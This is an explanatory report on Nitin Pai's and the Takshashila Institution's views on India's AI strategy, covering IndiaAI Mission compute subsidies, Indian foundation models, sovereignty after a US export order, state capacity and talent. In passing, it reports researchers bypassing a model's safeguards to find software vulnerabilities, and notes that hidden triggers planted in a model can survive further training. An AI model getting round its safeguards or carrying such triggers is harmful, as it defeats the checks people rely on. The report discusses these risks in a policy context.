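# Nitin Pai on a national AI strategy for India: compute, talent and state capacity

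## Who is Nitin Pai, and what is the Indian AI programme he comments on?

Nitin Pai is an Indian writer on public policy who co-founded and directs the Takshashila Institution, a think tank and school of public policy in Bengaluru. He writes about subjects from defence economics to space, and in recent years he has argued, alone and with colleagues, about what India should do in artificial intelligence (AI). He comments on the IndiaAI Mission, the national programme through which the Indian government subsidises computing power for AI and backs the companies and institutes that build Indian AI models.

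According to *Nitin Pai*, his profile on the Takshashila Institution's website, Pai teaches international relations and public policy there and writes The Intersection, a fortnightly column for the newspaper Mint. He also spent more than a decade as a technology policymaker in the Singapore government. On a personal page titled *Where I overstate my case, exaggerate my achievements*, Pai writes that he and his co-founders started Takshashila to champion India's national interest and constitutional values, and that he personally looks to individual liberty, free markets and reason for a just society. These two commitments can conflict in AI policy, because fear of foreign control is a reason for public spending on chips and distrust of state-directed industry is a reason against it.

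Takshashila's researchers routinely judge technology policy, including AI policy, by India's national interest. In *A Pathway to AI Governance*, Reddy, Pai and colleagues (2023) observe that efforts to govern AI around the world concentrate on ethics and safety, and they examine the structure of the industry instead. They divide the AI supply chain into four stages (data, computation, models and applications) and ask what outcome would be desirable at each. Their broad view of the national interest covers a diversified supply of the building blocks of AI, which they tie to strategic autonomy, as well as human flourishing, democracy, competition between firms and the environmental impact of very large models.

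### The IndiaAI Mission

India's cabinet approved the Mission on 7 March 2024. That December, Jitin Prasada, a junior minister, told the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament, that the Mission's outlay was ₹10,371.92 crore over five years. A crore is ten million, so this is nearly 104 billion rupees, or roughly $1.2 to 1.3 billion at the exchange rates of the time.

The Mission has seven pillars: compute, Indian models, datasets, applications, skills, finance for startups, and safety. Compute, the chips and data centres on which developers train and run AI models, takes by far the largest share of the money, about ₹4,563 crore or 44 per cent. *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) cites an analysis by Bharath Reddy, Pai's colleague and co-author, who put compute subsidies at over 40 per cent of the total and saw little sign of money reaching the other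 pillars. Even so, by July 2026 the government had approved 543 data and AI labs and awarded 686 student fellowships under those pillars, according to the news agency ANI (*India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs*, 2026).

The compute pillar is mostly a subsidy for renting graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic for training and running most AI models. Private companies, including Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta Data Services, bid to supply GPU time, and the government adds the successful bidders to a list of approved suppliers. Startups, small firms, researchers, universities and public agencies then apply for GPU hours through an online portal, with extra review for larger requests. The user pays part of the bill, and the government pays the supplier the rest.

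Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) put the average lowest bid, after three rounds, at nearly ₹115 per GPU hour, and at around ₹140 for the H100, a high-end chip from the American company Nvidia. Singh (2026), in *India's AI compute race*, gives the subsidised price for users as about ₹65 an hour, some 70 US cents, and quotes a consultant, Abhijeet Kate, who says the subsidy typically covers 40 to 60 per cent of the cost. If a user pays ₹65 of a ₹115 bill, the government pays about 43 per cent, which is within Kate's range. Pratyush Kumar, co-founder of the Bengaluru startup Sarvam AI, spoke of a 40 per cent discount in posts that Kanchwala reported in November 2026 in *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*. Kate also told Singh that a seven-day limit on leases creates a real risk for startups engaged in fine-tuning,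 which means training an existing model further for a particular job.

The number of GPUs has grown well past the government's first plan, which was to provide 10,000 or more (PMIndia, *Public AI Compute Infrastructure of 10,000 or more GPUs to be Established*, 2024). In January 2025 the government announced that the first bidding round had yielded 18,693 GPUs from ten companies, including 12,896 H100s. The total had reached about 38,000 by early 2026, and Singh at the end of June and Sahdev in August still put it at "more than 38,000". Business Standard reported in October that the latest round would add another 10,000, bringing the total to about 48,000. The government's stated aim is 100,000. ThePrint's *Modi’s high-stakes push for sovereign AI faces reality check* (2026), a Bloomberg report, put the whole country's stock of high-end GPUs at fewer than 80,000 and the American stock at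 roughly a hundred times as many.

Supply seems to have outpaced use so far. In August 2026 Prasada told parliament that the Mission had approved 237 projects for subsidised compute and granted them 9.3 million GPU hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Running round the clock, 38,000 GPUs would provide that many hours in about ten days, though the 9.3 million figure may exclude compute the government has allotted to builders of large models. Two months later a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", so the government intended to encourage suppliers to sell capacity to customers worldwide at commercial rates until Indian demand picked up.

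It also changed the terms of the newest round. The government will buy five years' worth of GPU time from the winning bidders and allocate it as applicants come forward, which moves much of the risk of idle chips from the suppliers to the taxpayer. At ₹115 an hour, five years of continuous time on 10,000 GPUs would cost about ₹5,000 crore, more than the Mission's entire compute budget, so officials must be counting on a much lower bulk price, fewer hours or additional funding.

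Although overall uptake has been low, not everyone who wants GPUs can get them. Bloomberg reported in June that BharatGen, a publicly supported model builder, was still waiting for government-backed chips for its next and much larger model. Both can be true because training a large model requires many powerful chips working together for weeks or months. Omprakash Subbarao, head of the Indian Institute of Science's research and development arm, told Singh that a major portion of the Mission's GPUs are better suited to inference (running a finished model) than to training at the frontier. The state is also buying some compute outright. In the August reply, Prasada mentioned a purchase order for a system of about 1.1 exaflops, or 1.1 billion billion operations a second, at a government data centre in Delhi.

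### The Indian models

Besides compute, the Mission supports developers of foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks, such as translation and customer service. On 30 January 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek had startled the industry, the government invited Indian firms to propose their own models. The Diplomat (2025) reported that this settled a debate in Indian policy and business circles over whether the country should build foundation models.

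The aim is usually called sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can build, run or control without depending on a foreign company or government. People disagree about how much of the technology this must cover. *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), from the government's press office, PIB, describes Sarvam's platform as developed, deployed and governed entirely in India, yet Nvidia supplied technical support for the training. Abhishek Singh, the Mission's first chief executive, gave Bloomberg an example of how ownership can be of little use without control. In 2025 Microsoft, citing sanctions, blocked the Indian refiner Nayara Energy from its own data on Microsoft's servers. Under a strict definition of sovereignty, India would also need its own chips, which are some way off. The electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said in November 2026 that the roadmap for an Indian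 GPU was still being settled, according to Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*.

By February 2026 the government had selected 12 organisations to build models, and by August it had backed 20 proposals. Twelve are for large multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, and eight are for small language models. The applicants keep the intellectual property. Sarvam is the best known of them. The press office valued the financial and compute support for Sarvam at ₹246.72 crore, about 2.4 per cent of the Mission's outlay. Kumar insists that none of this reached Sarvam as cash and that the subsidy went to the GPU suppliers. Most of the company's funding is private. Bloomberg reported in June that Sarvam was raising about $300 million from investors, some ten times the public support.

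Several of the builders presented work at the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in New Delhi that February. Sarvam presented two language models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* states that the company trained both from scratch, entirely in India, on compute from the Mission. Both models are open-weight, so anyone can download, run and adapt them. Open Source For You's *Sarvam Releases 30B And 105B LLMs Under Apache 2.0* dates the official release to 6 March.

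BharatGen, supported by the government's Department of Science and Technology, launched Param2, a 17-billion-parameter model that covers 22 Indian languages. Its chief executive, Rishi Bal, defended the modest size in an interview with Padmanabhan (2026), in *'Most real-world use cases don’t need trillion-parameter AI'*. Four months later, Bloomberg reported that BharatGen planned a trillion-parameter model, which is a little at odds with his remark. Ananth Nagaraj, co-founder of Gnani.ai, another of the funded companies, told Outlook Business that it had a five-billion-parameter voice-to-voice model that worked in six languages. Prasada's August reply also lists a video generation model from Avataar AI among the launches.

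Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gives an outside assessment of the two models, dated April. The firm tests models from many developers and combines each model's results into one index score. Sarvam's larger model scored 18 and the smaller one 12, compared with 8 for its previous model, which the company had built on one from the French firm Mistral. Among open-weight models of about the same size, Mistral Small 4 scored 27 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B scored 33. Sarvam 105B did comparatively well on some agentic tasks, in which a model works through a job in several steps, but very badly on a hard test of coding and computer use, where it scored 1.5 per cent against 20.5 per cent for the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air.

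On 22 November 2026 Sarvam released a new version of its model, Sarvam-105B-1711. 葉 (2026) reported in *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行* that its average over eight tests of conversational agents rose from 42.6 for the February version to 73.9, and its score on Indian languages rose from 30.1 to 79.1. On the same eight tests, according to Kanchwala's report, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite averages 74.0 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna 66.3. Flash-Lite is one of Google's light, cheap models, so Sarvam has matched the leading companies' inexpensive models but not their best. A compressed version runs on a single graphics card with 96 gigabytes of memory, so a bank or government office that wants to keep its data in-house could run it.

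At a developer conference in July, Kumar announced a model of more than a trillion parameters, which Sarvam is training from scratch in India to compete in coding, cybersecurity and scientific research. Kanchwala reports in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* that Kumar expected it within six months, which would mean by the end of January 2027.

### Pai's writings on AI

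Pai has written little on AI policy under his name alone, and colleagues at Takshashila have published on it without him. Chitnis (2023), in *Rebooting AI in India*, for example, is the work of Shailesh Chitnis only, and Reddy's analysis of the Mission's budget is likewise Reddy's own. The main texts that carry Pai's name are these:

- November 2023, revised June 2024: *A Pathway to AI Governance*, a discussion document on the AI supply chain. Pai wrote it with Bharath Reddy, Rijesh Panicker, Satya Sahu and Sridhar Krishna.
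- 10 February 2025: Pai (2025), in *India can play a role in shaping how AI diffuses through society*, a Mint column on diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use. Pai wrote it alone.
- January 2026: Sharma, Kadiyala and colleagues (2026), in *India Must Architect Sectoral Plurilateral Blocs to Overcome Geopolitical Coercion*, a policy brief that proposes small groups of cooperating countries. Pai is the last named of five authors, and the brief grew out of a collective brainstorming exercise at Takshashila.
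- Takshashila Institution's *Putting India on the road to becoming an AI superpower*, the recommendations of an expert group that the institute hosted. Pai was one of several members, who took part in a personal capacity.

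## Should India pay for its own computing power and foundation models?

Pai has answered this question mainly in joint work. In the Takshashila Institution paper *A Pathway to AI Governance*, he and his co-authors favour some public spending on compute and models, but much less than India would need to compete with the largest American companies. His own February 2025 Mint column gives a reason to care less about who builds the models and more about who uses them. Both texts predate the American government's June 2026 order, which cut Indian users off from two of the world's most capable models.

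### Data, compute and models in *A Pathway to AI Governance*

Reddy, Pai and colleagues begin by observing that a single company can control several stages of the AI supply chain at once. Google designs chips, holds large amounts of private data, trains models and puts them into its own products. A startup that rents computing power from such a company may also have to compete with it. Most of India's AI industry builds applications, the last stage of the chain, and the authors note that even there it relies heavily on models from companies like Google and Microsoft.

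India looks strongest in data. By 2022 Indians were using nearly 20 gigabytes of mobile data a month, and the authors expect the country to be among the world's largest producers of data. They want individuals to decide who may use their data, as in India's Account Aggregator framework, which lets people share their records at one financial firm with another. They concede that the framework's consent system does not suit training models. For training, they look to material that taxpayers have already paid for, such as the multilingual archives of the public broadcasters Doordarshan and All India Radio. Medical data is a gap, and participants at a roundtable told the authors that health applications rely on American and British datasets, which may not fit Indian patients.

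Indian developers mostly rent their compute from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The authors recommended that India create "sovereign computing resources", meaning clusters of chips, data centres and networks, for military and government work, and that industry and academia should benefit from them too. They also considered a public supercomputer on which startups could rent time, which would serve much the same purpose as the Mission's subsidised GPUs. They had doubts about this idea because Nvidia's H100 chips were scarce, and competitors abroad might have a faster generation by the time the government had bought enough of them.

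The scarcity has since eased, as the Mission's first bidding round showed, but each purchase of Nvidia chips deepens a dependence that the authors also warn about. Most AI software runs on CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary programming platform, so a state that buys GPUs to become independent still relies on one American supplier. The authors tentatively suggest that India have its many chip designers develop software that would let AI programs run on other makers' chips.

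How much compute India needs depends on what it wants to build, which the authors call the "compute conundrum". If artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) would bring clear geopolitical advantages, a state has reason to train very large models and build the clusters for them. For farming, health care or teaching, smaller models trained on the right data may be enough. The authors lean towards smaller models and a modest domestic capacity, but acknowledge that India had no reliable measure of its existing compute or accurate estimate of future demand.

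They are also less sure about public compute for business than their recommendation suggests. They close by asking, among other questions, whether there is a valid argument for a domestic AI cloud for industry and academia, although they recommended something very like one nearly thirty pages earlier. They firmly support public compute only for military and government use.

The paper also discusses adding capacity without state ownership. In May 2024 People+AI, an initiative of the non-profit EkStep Foundation, launched Open Cloud Compute, a planned network through which customers could rent capacity from many small data centres. Reddy, Pai and colleagues think it could loosen the hold of the big cloud companies, but they worry about who would run it. India's main digital payments system, UPI, has a single operator that limits how many transactions outside apps may handle, and the authors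 think that kind of rule distorts the market.

The authors would rather India give regular grants to open-source model projects, Indian or foreign, than have the state reinvent what already exists. Participants at the roundtable suggested paying for open models that provide services people need but cannot afford, such as oral cancer screening. But image recognition that helps a doctor can also help an army, so the authors regard restricted access to such technology as a serious vulnerability and want India to have strategic autonomy in it. They do not conclude that India must train a frontier model, one that matches the best in the world.

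### Pai's case for diffusion

Pai published his column eleven days after the government's call for Indian foundation models. He argues that DeepSeek's success showed that American claims of unbeatable supremacy were extravagant, and that anyone with above-average computer skills could now hope to run an open-source model close to the state of the art. If good models are that easy to get, he reasons, the value in AI will shift from developing it to spreading it much sooner than people had expected.

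Pai compares AI with fire, electricity and computing, which changed every part of the economy. He argues that because its effects compound, countries, firms or individuals that adopt it early could take a lead and keep it. Public policy can influence how AI spreads, so he wants policymakers to attend to how India adopts AI "as much as how India builds it". That wording is compatible with public spending on models, so citing the column as an argument against the Mission would be wrong.

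Cheap models may not lead to an early shift in value away from the companies that build them. Investors still value these companies very highly. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, was valued at $965 billion in its May 2026 funding round, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). This does not refute Pai, because a valuation reflects the profits investors expect from one company and leaves out what its customers gain. But fifteen months after his column, money had not obviously moved away from the builders.

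His comparison with electricity also supports his point only in part. Most countries that grew rich with electric power did not invent the generator, but they did generate most of their electricity at home. A country that uses AI through an American company's servers is not producing the equivalent at home.

### What can public money buy?

Some of Pai's colleagues at Takshashila are more sceptical of public compute than the paper he co-wrote, and he may not share their views. Their Moneycontrol commentary on the government's original plan, *GoI's Rs 10,000 crore plan for a 'sovereign AI' computing infrastructure*, accepts that AI could transform farming, health care and education but objects to the state paying for the computers. It argues that public money would do more good in areas that private companies do not usually serve.

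This conflicts with the co-authored paper over industry and academia, although the two positions are compatible if the state pays for military and government compute and leaves startups to rent from private suppliers. The low uptake of the Mission's GPUs gives the sceptics some support, but BharatGen's wait for chips suggests that a subsidy for large training clusters might still be useful.

In March 2026, after the Delhi summit, the Takshashila Institution published a fuller alternative, *Not The AI Sovereignty We Want, But The One We Can Get*. The paper argues that India probably cannot build every layer of the technology itself. It predicts that a few companies will dominate the most advanced models, which it would accept if they came from several countries, even if none were Indian. India could then concentrate on open-source models and on uses that foreign companies neglect because the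 people they would serve have little money.

One of their examples is an app that identifies crop pests. It would use a specialised model, trained on local soils, weather and diseases, to identify the pests, and a small language model to let the farmer talk to the app in her own language. A large model would be impractical at that scale. They argue that the obstacle to such projects is data, because many of the necessary datasets do not exist and researchers would have to build them with farmers and other experts.

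They support their case by comparing budgets. The Mission has about $1.2 billion over five years, or $0.24 billion a year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made capital expenditures of $91 billion in 2025, about 380 times the Mission's annual average. If only the 44 per cent of the Mission's budget that goes to compute is counted, Alphabet spent about 860 times as much.

The comparison is rough because Alphabet's spending also pays for the data centres behind search, YouTube and its cloud business, while the Mission's subsidy covers only part of the price of each GPU hour. Even if only a tenth of Alphabet's spending went towards AI models, that tenth would be 38 times the Mission's annual budget. The gap is a good argument against trying to match frontier models with the present budget. It has little bearing on smaller models, since Sarvam trained its 105-billion-parameter model with under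 $30 million of public support.

Another colleague, Anwesha Sen, argued for more domestic infrastructure in *Building India's Data Centres* (2025). She found that India produced about 20 per cent of the world's data but had about 1 per cent of its data centre capacity, 1.2 gigawatts out of 114. However, the volume of data a country produces is a poor guide to how much AI computing its firms would buy. Sen attributes the low capacity mainly to weak domestic demand. Most Indian firms are content with global cloud platforms, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 87 per cent of the market for rented cloud infrastructure.

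Her figures also suggest that the Mission is not short of data centre capacity. She assumes that half of a data centre's power goes to computing and that an H100 draws at most 700 watts, so 38,000 such chips would need about 53 megawatts, less than 5 per cent of India's total data centre capacity in April 2025. Power supply would seriously constrain a programme of Alphabet's size, but it does not explain the Mission's difficulties. Sen recommends making the grid more reliable and building AI data centres for particular sectors where they are needed, rather than simply adding capacity.

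### Could a foreign government cut India off?

A strategy of diffusion assumes that India can keep using what others have built, which many Indian technologists doubt. After the Biden administration moved to restrict GPU exports in January 2025, iSPIRT, a think tank for the Indian software industry, argued that being just the "use-case capital" for AI was the wrong course. The rule would have allowed India to import the equivalent of only 50,000 H100s from 2025 to 2027, according to Takshashila Institution's *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026). The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

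Business Today's *India's ChatGPT obsession is no measure of AI success* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam, compared India's reliance on foreign AI to its colonial trade. India once exported raw cotton and imported finished cloth, and Raghavan said it now exports data and imports intelligence. His company sells an alternative to imported AI, but the argument does not depend on him. A bank that builds its fraud checks on a foreign model has to replace them if it loses access to the model. The skills needed to train a model take years to acquire, so a country that starts only after it is cut off will be too late. On this reasoning, India should build models even if they are second-rate at first.

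Events in June 2026 tested the argument. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, it received an export control directive, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive required it to bar all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the directive. ThePrint's *India’s best defence against an AI cut-off is a coalition* reported that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

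India was Anthropic's second-largest market, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*, and the Indian firm Tata Consultancy Services had announced a partnership covering 50,000 employees the day before. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 returned first to a set of American organisations, while Anthropic continued to negotiate with the government over access for others.

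Sources disagree on whether Washington lifted its restrictions on Mythos 5. Financial Express' *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026) reported that they remained, while Anthropic and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) both describe the controls on the two models as lifted. The difference may have mattered little in India at first, because lifting the restrictions did not by itself give Indian organisations access. According to Kapoor and Zutshi, India had asked for access to Mythos to study its use in protecting banks and telecom networks.

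The episode confirms that a foreign government can withdraw a model within hours and without giving detailed reasons. The damage was limited because Indian firms, which lost Anthropic's newest models for nearly three weeks, could still use its older, slightly weaker ones. Americans lost access too, which presumably added to the pressure for a quick settlement. Indian users cannot count on that pressure again, because the order targeted only foreigners, and if American companies learn to check nationality, the next one could leave American customers unaffected. Bove mentions the continuing risk that the government could switch off Anthropic's models again.

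Anthropic also restricts its strongest models by its own choice. It first gave Mythos to a handful of organisations because it judged existing safeguards insufficient, then released a public version less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In September it made Fable 5.1 generally available but kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in areas like cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Most Indian users faced a short delay, but a bank or telecom company that wants the best available tool to find flaws in its own software may get no access at all.

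Indian ownership would solve only part of this. A Sarvam model on an Indian server would have kept working in June, but it could not have replaced Mythos. According to The Pioneer's *The fable lesson*, a competitive frontier model would need far more computing power than India has and a domestic chip industry, which does not yet exist. Mohandas Pai, a former chief financial officer of Infosys and not to be confused with Nitin Pai, responded to the order by proposing a sovereign AI fund of ₹50,000 crore a year. That is about 24 times the Mission's average annual budget, but only about an eighteenth of what Alphabet spent in 2025. The fund would not remove India's dependence on foreign chips either. A ban on chip exports would leave existing Indian models running, but it could prevent India from training their successors.

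### Are open-weight models enough?

Open-weight models are a much cheaper protection against sudden withdrawal. Once an Indian company has copied a model to its own machines, an order from Washington cannot switch it off. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho, argued in June that India should use smaller and open-source models, including Chinese ones, The Next Web reported. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, also saw an opening for cheap Chinese models. The best open-weight models are now some months behind the frontier, but that delay matters little for translation, customer service or advice to farmers.

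The Fable affair offers some evidence of how open models compare. The American order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. When Anthropic repeated the tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, the successor to a Chinese open-source model. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the bypass was harmless, and the task was routine, so the result doesn't prove that open models equal Mythos. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

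S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's electronics and IT ministry, said the government could test critical code with other models that were 60 to 70 per cent as capable as Mythos, according to Financial Express. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how capability was measured. The gap could matter a great deal in cybersecurity, because a defender has to find a flaw before an attacker with a better model does.

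Open weights also need chips to run on. The Mission's GPUs could be more useful for this than their record in training suggests, since many are better suited to running finished models. A reserve of such chips in India, with open models already installed, would let essential services continue through a cut-off like the one in June. If Chinese developers stopped publishing new weights, India's copies would still work but would fall further behind the frontier.

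Trust is a separate problem. In an April 2026 paper on chip exports, Takshashila Institution researchers recommend that India use American, Chinese and Indian models for different purposes. For ordinary business, they think further training can correct the main faults of a Chinese model, such as censorship. For defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure, they rule out models whose training an adversary may have influenced. Nobody can fully audit the original training data afterwards, and some hidden triggers, which make a model behave differently when given a particular input, can survive further training.

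For these sensitive uses, the researchers want India to adapt reliable open-source models on infrastructure it controls, and say it need not train frontier models from scratch. They cite Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model as a sign that this approach works, but Sarvam trained that model from scratch, which is largely why an Indian agency might trust it. If India will not use a Chinese base model for defence, it must either rely on an open model from a friendlier country or pay to train one at home. Training one at home seems affordable, since Sarvam's subsidy was modest, though its February model was weaker than foreign open-weight models of similar size.

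## What should the Indian state do, and where will the talent come from?

Training a model in India may be affordable, but the government also needs officials who can choose projects, write contracts and notice when a programme is failing. State capacity is a government's ability to design policies and carry them out well, and many Indian writers on policy think that a government with little of it should take on few tasks. Pai partly agrees. In his own writing, he wants the state to fund education, set priorities in technology and draw on firms and independent institutions for much of the work. However, a collective text by his institution applies the argument to AI most fully.

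### The argument from state capacity

In *Sequencing in the construction of State capacity*, the economist Ajay Shah argues that a state should take on only what it can do, and should succeed at simple tasks before it tries harder ones. He believes India has a crisis of state capacity, in which many policies fail when officials try to carry them out.

Takshashila Institution's *Pathways to AI Sovereignty for India* applied this reasoning to the IndiaAI Mission in early 2025. The post credits the research team's collective deliberations and does not name Pai, so it is weak evidence of his own opinion. The researchers think the Mission spreads a modest budget too thinly over seven pillars. They are particularly worried that the 44 per cent for compute and the 19 per cent for innovation centres that work on large models could become a "spray-and-pray" approach, like that of a venture capitalist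 who backs many companies and hopes that one succeeds.

Because of India's "low state capacity", they want the Mission to aim only at building capability for now, and to intervene as little as possible. The government would concentrate on a few pillars, such as a unified data platform that private firms could use. Retraining India's software and services workers for AI would be a medium-term priority.

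Their criticism of the Mission is only partly fair. Compute and the innovation centres together take 63 per cent of the money, so the budget is less scattered than you might expect from the number of pillars. Backing several developers is also reasonable when nobody knows which will do well, and it requires less foresight from officials than picking one. The criticism is stronger for very large models, which need so many chips at once that twenty modest grants might not produce one. Their proposed goal is also loose. They call basic capability in compute, data, models and applications an essential shield in case India loses all access to foreign AI, and a government that pursued all four would end up with much the same Mission.

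Building a data platform may not be easy for a weak state either. *A Pathway to AI Governance*, a Takshashila Institution paper by Pai and his co-authors, explains that government data often lies in isolated databases and in formats unsuitable for training models. Participants at their roundtable added that someone would have to clean the data, agree on common standards and train staff. The paper proposes a new agency of data scientists and cybersecurity experts to plan this work, audit government bodies and enforce the standards. To protect privacy, it would be limited to non-personal and anonymised data.

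Pai and his co-authors also cite a test by Vijay Kelkar and Ajay Shah, who argue that a state's hardest tasks involve many transactions, official discretion, high stakes for individuals and some secrecy. By this test, auditing the data of many departments looks harder than subsidising GPUs for 237 projects. The better reason to give the government this job is that no company can make a ministry release its records. Pai and his co-authors add that AI could ease the shortage of state capacity by handling large volumes of transactions and leaving less to officials' discretion, though a government first needs some skill to buy and supervise such systems.

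### How far does Pai share this view?

Pai agrees that the Indian state is weak, but he attributes much of this to a shortage of staff. In a podcast interview, Rajagopalan and Pai's *Nitin Pai on Educating Citizens*, he said India had too few administrators, doctors, police officers and firefighters for its population. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) had made a similar diagnosis. India's public employment fell from 19.5 million in 1995 to about 17.9 million in 2010, and its rate of public employment per head was one of the lowest in the G20.

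If the state is weak because it is understaffed, doing less is only a stopgap, and the government should also recruit and train people. Pai has spent much of his career on training. He told Rajagopalan that Takshashila was producing about 1,000 graduates a year and that he still thought this was not enough.

He is also wary of state direction of the economy. In the same interview, he called it unfortunate that governments everywhere intervene so much in markets. On his website, Pai summarises a January 2025 column on combat aircraft by saying that domestic production is stagnant for lack of competition. He titled an April 2025 column "Self-sufficiency requires federalism and economic freedom".

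Yet his most specific proposal for technology policy would create another government body. Three days before the government invited proposals for Indian foundation models, Pai (2025) called for a committee chaired by the prime minister, with seven senior ministers as members, in *A Cabinet Committee on Science and Technology Is a Must Today*. The committee would set overall direction, settle disputes between ministries and oversee strategic programmes, while individual departments and states would continue to govern technology in their own areas.

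He explains why in the Takshashila Institution's edited version of the column, *India must set up a Cabinet Committee on Science & Technology*. The railway ministry decided to electrify the whole network for environmental reasons, but the army relies on trains to move troops, and diesel locomotives do not depend on the power grid. Pai thinks AI will raise more conflicts of this kind. He would ask the committee, among other things, whether climate goals should come before energy-hungry data centres and whether India should rely on a foreign partner for a technology or develop its own.

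Such a committee would cost little, and it could help a government with limited capacity decide what not to do. But Pai does not name any programme that India should drop, and he mentions the national missions in AI, quantum computing, genomics and aerospace without asking for fewer. Senior ministers also could not do much about slow procurement or a department that will not share its data, because those failures happen several levels below them.

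In the same column he argues that the model India used for atomic energy and space will not work now, because expertise is spread across private industry, research institutes and public enterprises, and a programme has to bring in people, capital and knowledge from all of them. The Mission already does some of this by renting chips from private suppliers and supporting private model builders. This part of Pai's argument counts in favour of the Mission's design, whatever his colleagues think of its priorities.

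### Regulation and the division of labour

Pai and his co-authors want AI regulators to do little at first. They propose stricter rules for riskier uses and freedom for low-stakes ones, based on the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards agency. They also recommend light regulation of cloud companies, with an industry-led body setting and enforcing codes of conduct, as India's telecom regulator had suggested.

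They are suspicious of heavier rules partly because companies with an early lead can use regulation to keep out rivals. They note that executives at Microsoft and OpenAI had called for licences to operate the most powerful AI tools. They also side with critics of a 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. The critics said the letter exaggerated hypothetical dangers and ignored nearer ones, such as the concentration of power in a few companies.

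That judgement is somewhat dated, because the paper predates models as capable of hacking as Mythos. A regulator that looks only at the sector in which a firm uses AI could miss a danger from the model itself. The industry-led body would save officials work, but its largest members would presumably be Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and the authors worry about those companies' contracts and the fees they charge customers for moving data elsewhere.

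However, the authors also suggest tax breaks, subsidies and preferential government purchasing for Indian cloud companies. They want India to use the size of its market to bargain with foreign providers over taxes, liability and where they store data. Subsidies and purchasing preferences give officials discretion over who benefits, so these proposals fit poorly with the case for a state that does little.

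In his columns and in this joint paper, Pai takes a position between state-led and market-led development. The government would fund things with wide public benefits, such as open datasets and education. It would also protect competition, set priorities and secure computing power for its own and military use. Firms would build most models and applications, because they have more of the expertise and because competition pushes them to improve. Pai worked on a similar mix earlier in his career in Singapore, where he helped deregulate telecommunications and roll out broadband infrastructure.

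Pai summed up his October 2023 reply to a manifesto by the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen with a line about balancing growth and control: "the steering wheel is more important than the accelerator". The remark is too general to support any particular rule, but it separates him from those who want the state not to intervene.

### India's engineers and its missing researchers

India has a great many engineers and few leading AI researchers. *A Pathway to AI Governance* gives several figures that show the gap:

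- India has 16 per cent of the world's AI talent, according to the consultancy Bain, which ranks it among the top three countries.
- It produces nearly twice as many master's-level engineering graduates as the United States but fewer than a third as many PhDs.
- It ranks third in the number of AI papers but 16th on a measure that also counts how often other researchers cite them.
- More than 80 per cent of its top-tier AI researchers move abroad, according to the American think tank MacroPolo.

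The MacroPolo figure predates the Mission's GPUs, so it cannot show whether anyone has stayed because of better access to compute. Pai and his co-authors conclude that India probably has an advantage in building applications and a shortage of people who can design and train models. This makes a diffusion strategy easier to staff than a frontier research strategy. It also helps explain why Pai's colleague Chitnis wrote in 2023 that, apart from exporting its best brains, India had contributed very little to AI.

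The joint paper recommends more public and private research, and centres of excellence that can attract and train top researchers. At the roundtable, participants wanted companies to give universities data, equipment and money, as companies do in the United States. The paper closes with open questions, including how to reverse the brain drain, which Pai does not appear to have answered in his own columns.

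He has written more about universities. In *Explaining India's higher education decline*, an undated EducationWorld article apparently from about 2018, judging by its exchange rate, he argues that the state should fund higher education but not run it. He wants to let new institutions open freely, including for-profit ones, and to give vice chancellors nearly the independence of high court judges. He would move public money from elite institutions such as the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) to state colleges in smaller cities. In July 2024 he still held at least part of this view, calling for better state universities and many more places for students.

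These reforms would probably give India more competent engineers, but only after some years, and they could make the shortage of researchers worse. Times Higher Education's *India's new push for research and innovation must bridge old divides* names the IITs and the Indian Institute of Science among the institutions best placed to expand research in emerging fields. Taking money from the IITs would therefore conflict with the centres of excellence in the paper Pai co-wrote. The government could avoid this by funding teaching and research separately, with more teaching money for state colleges and competitive research grants for the strongest laboratories. Pai thinks the government should fund institutions whose work benefits people beyond their students, which could justify both kinds of funding.

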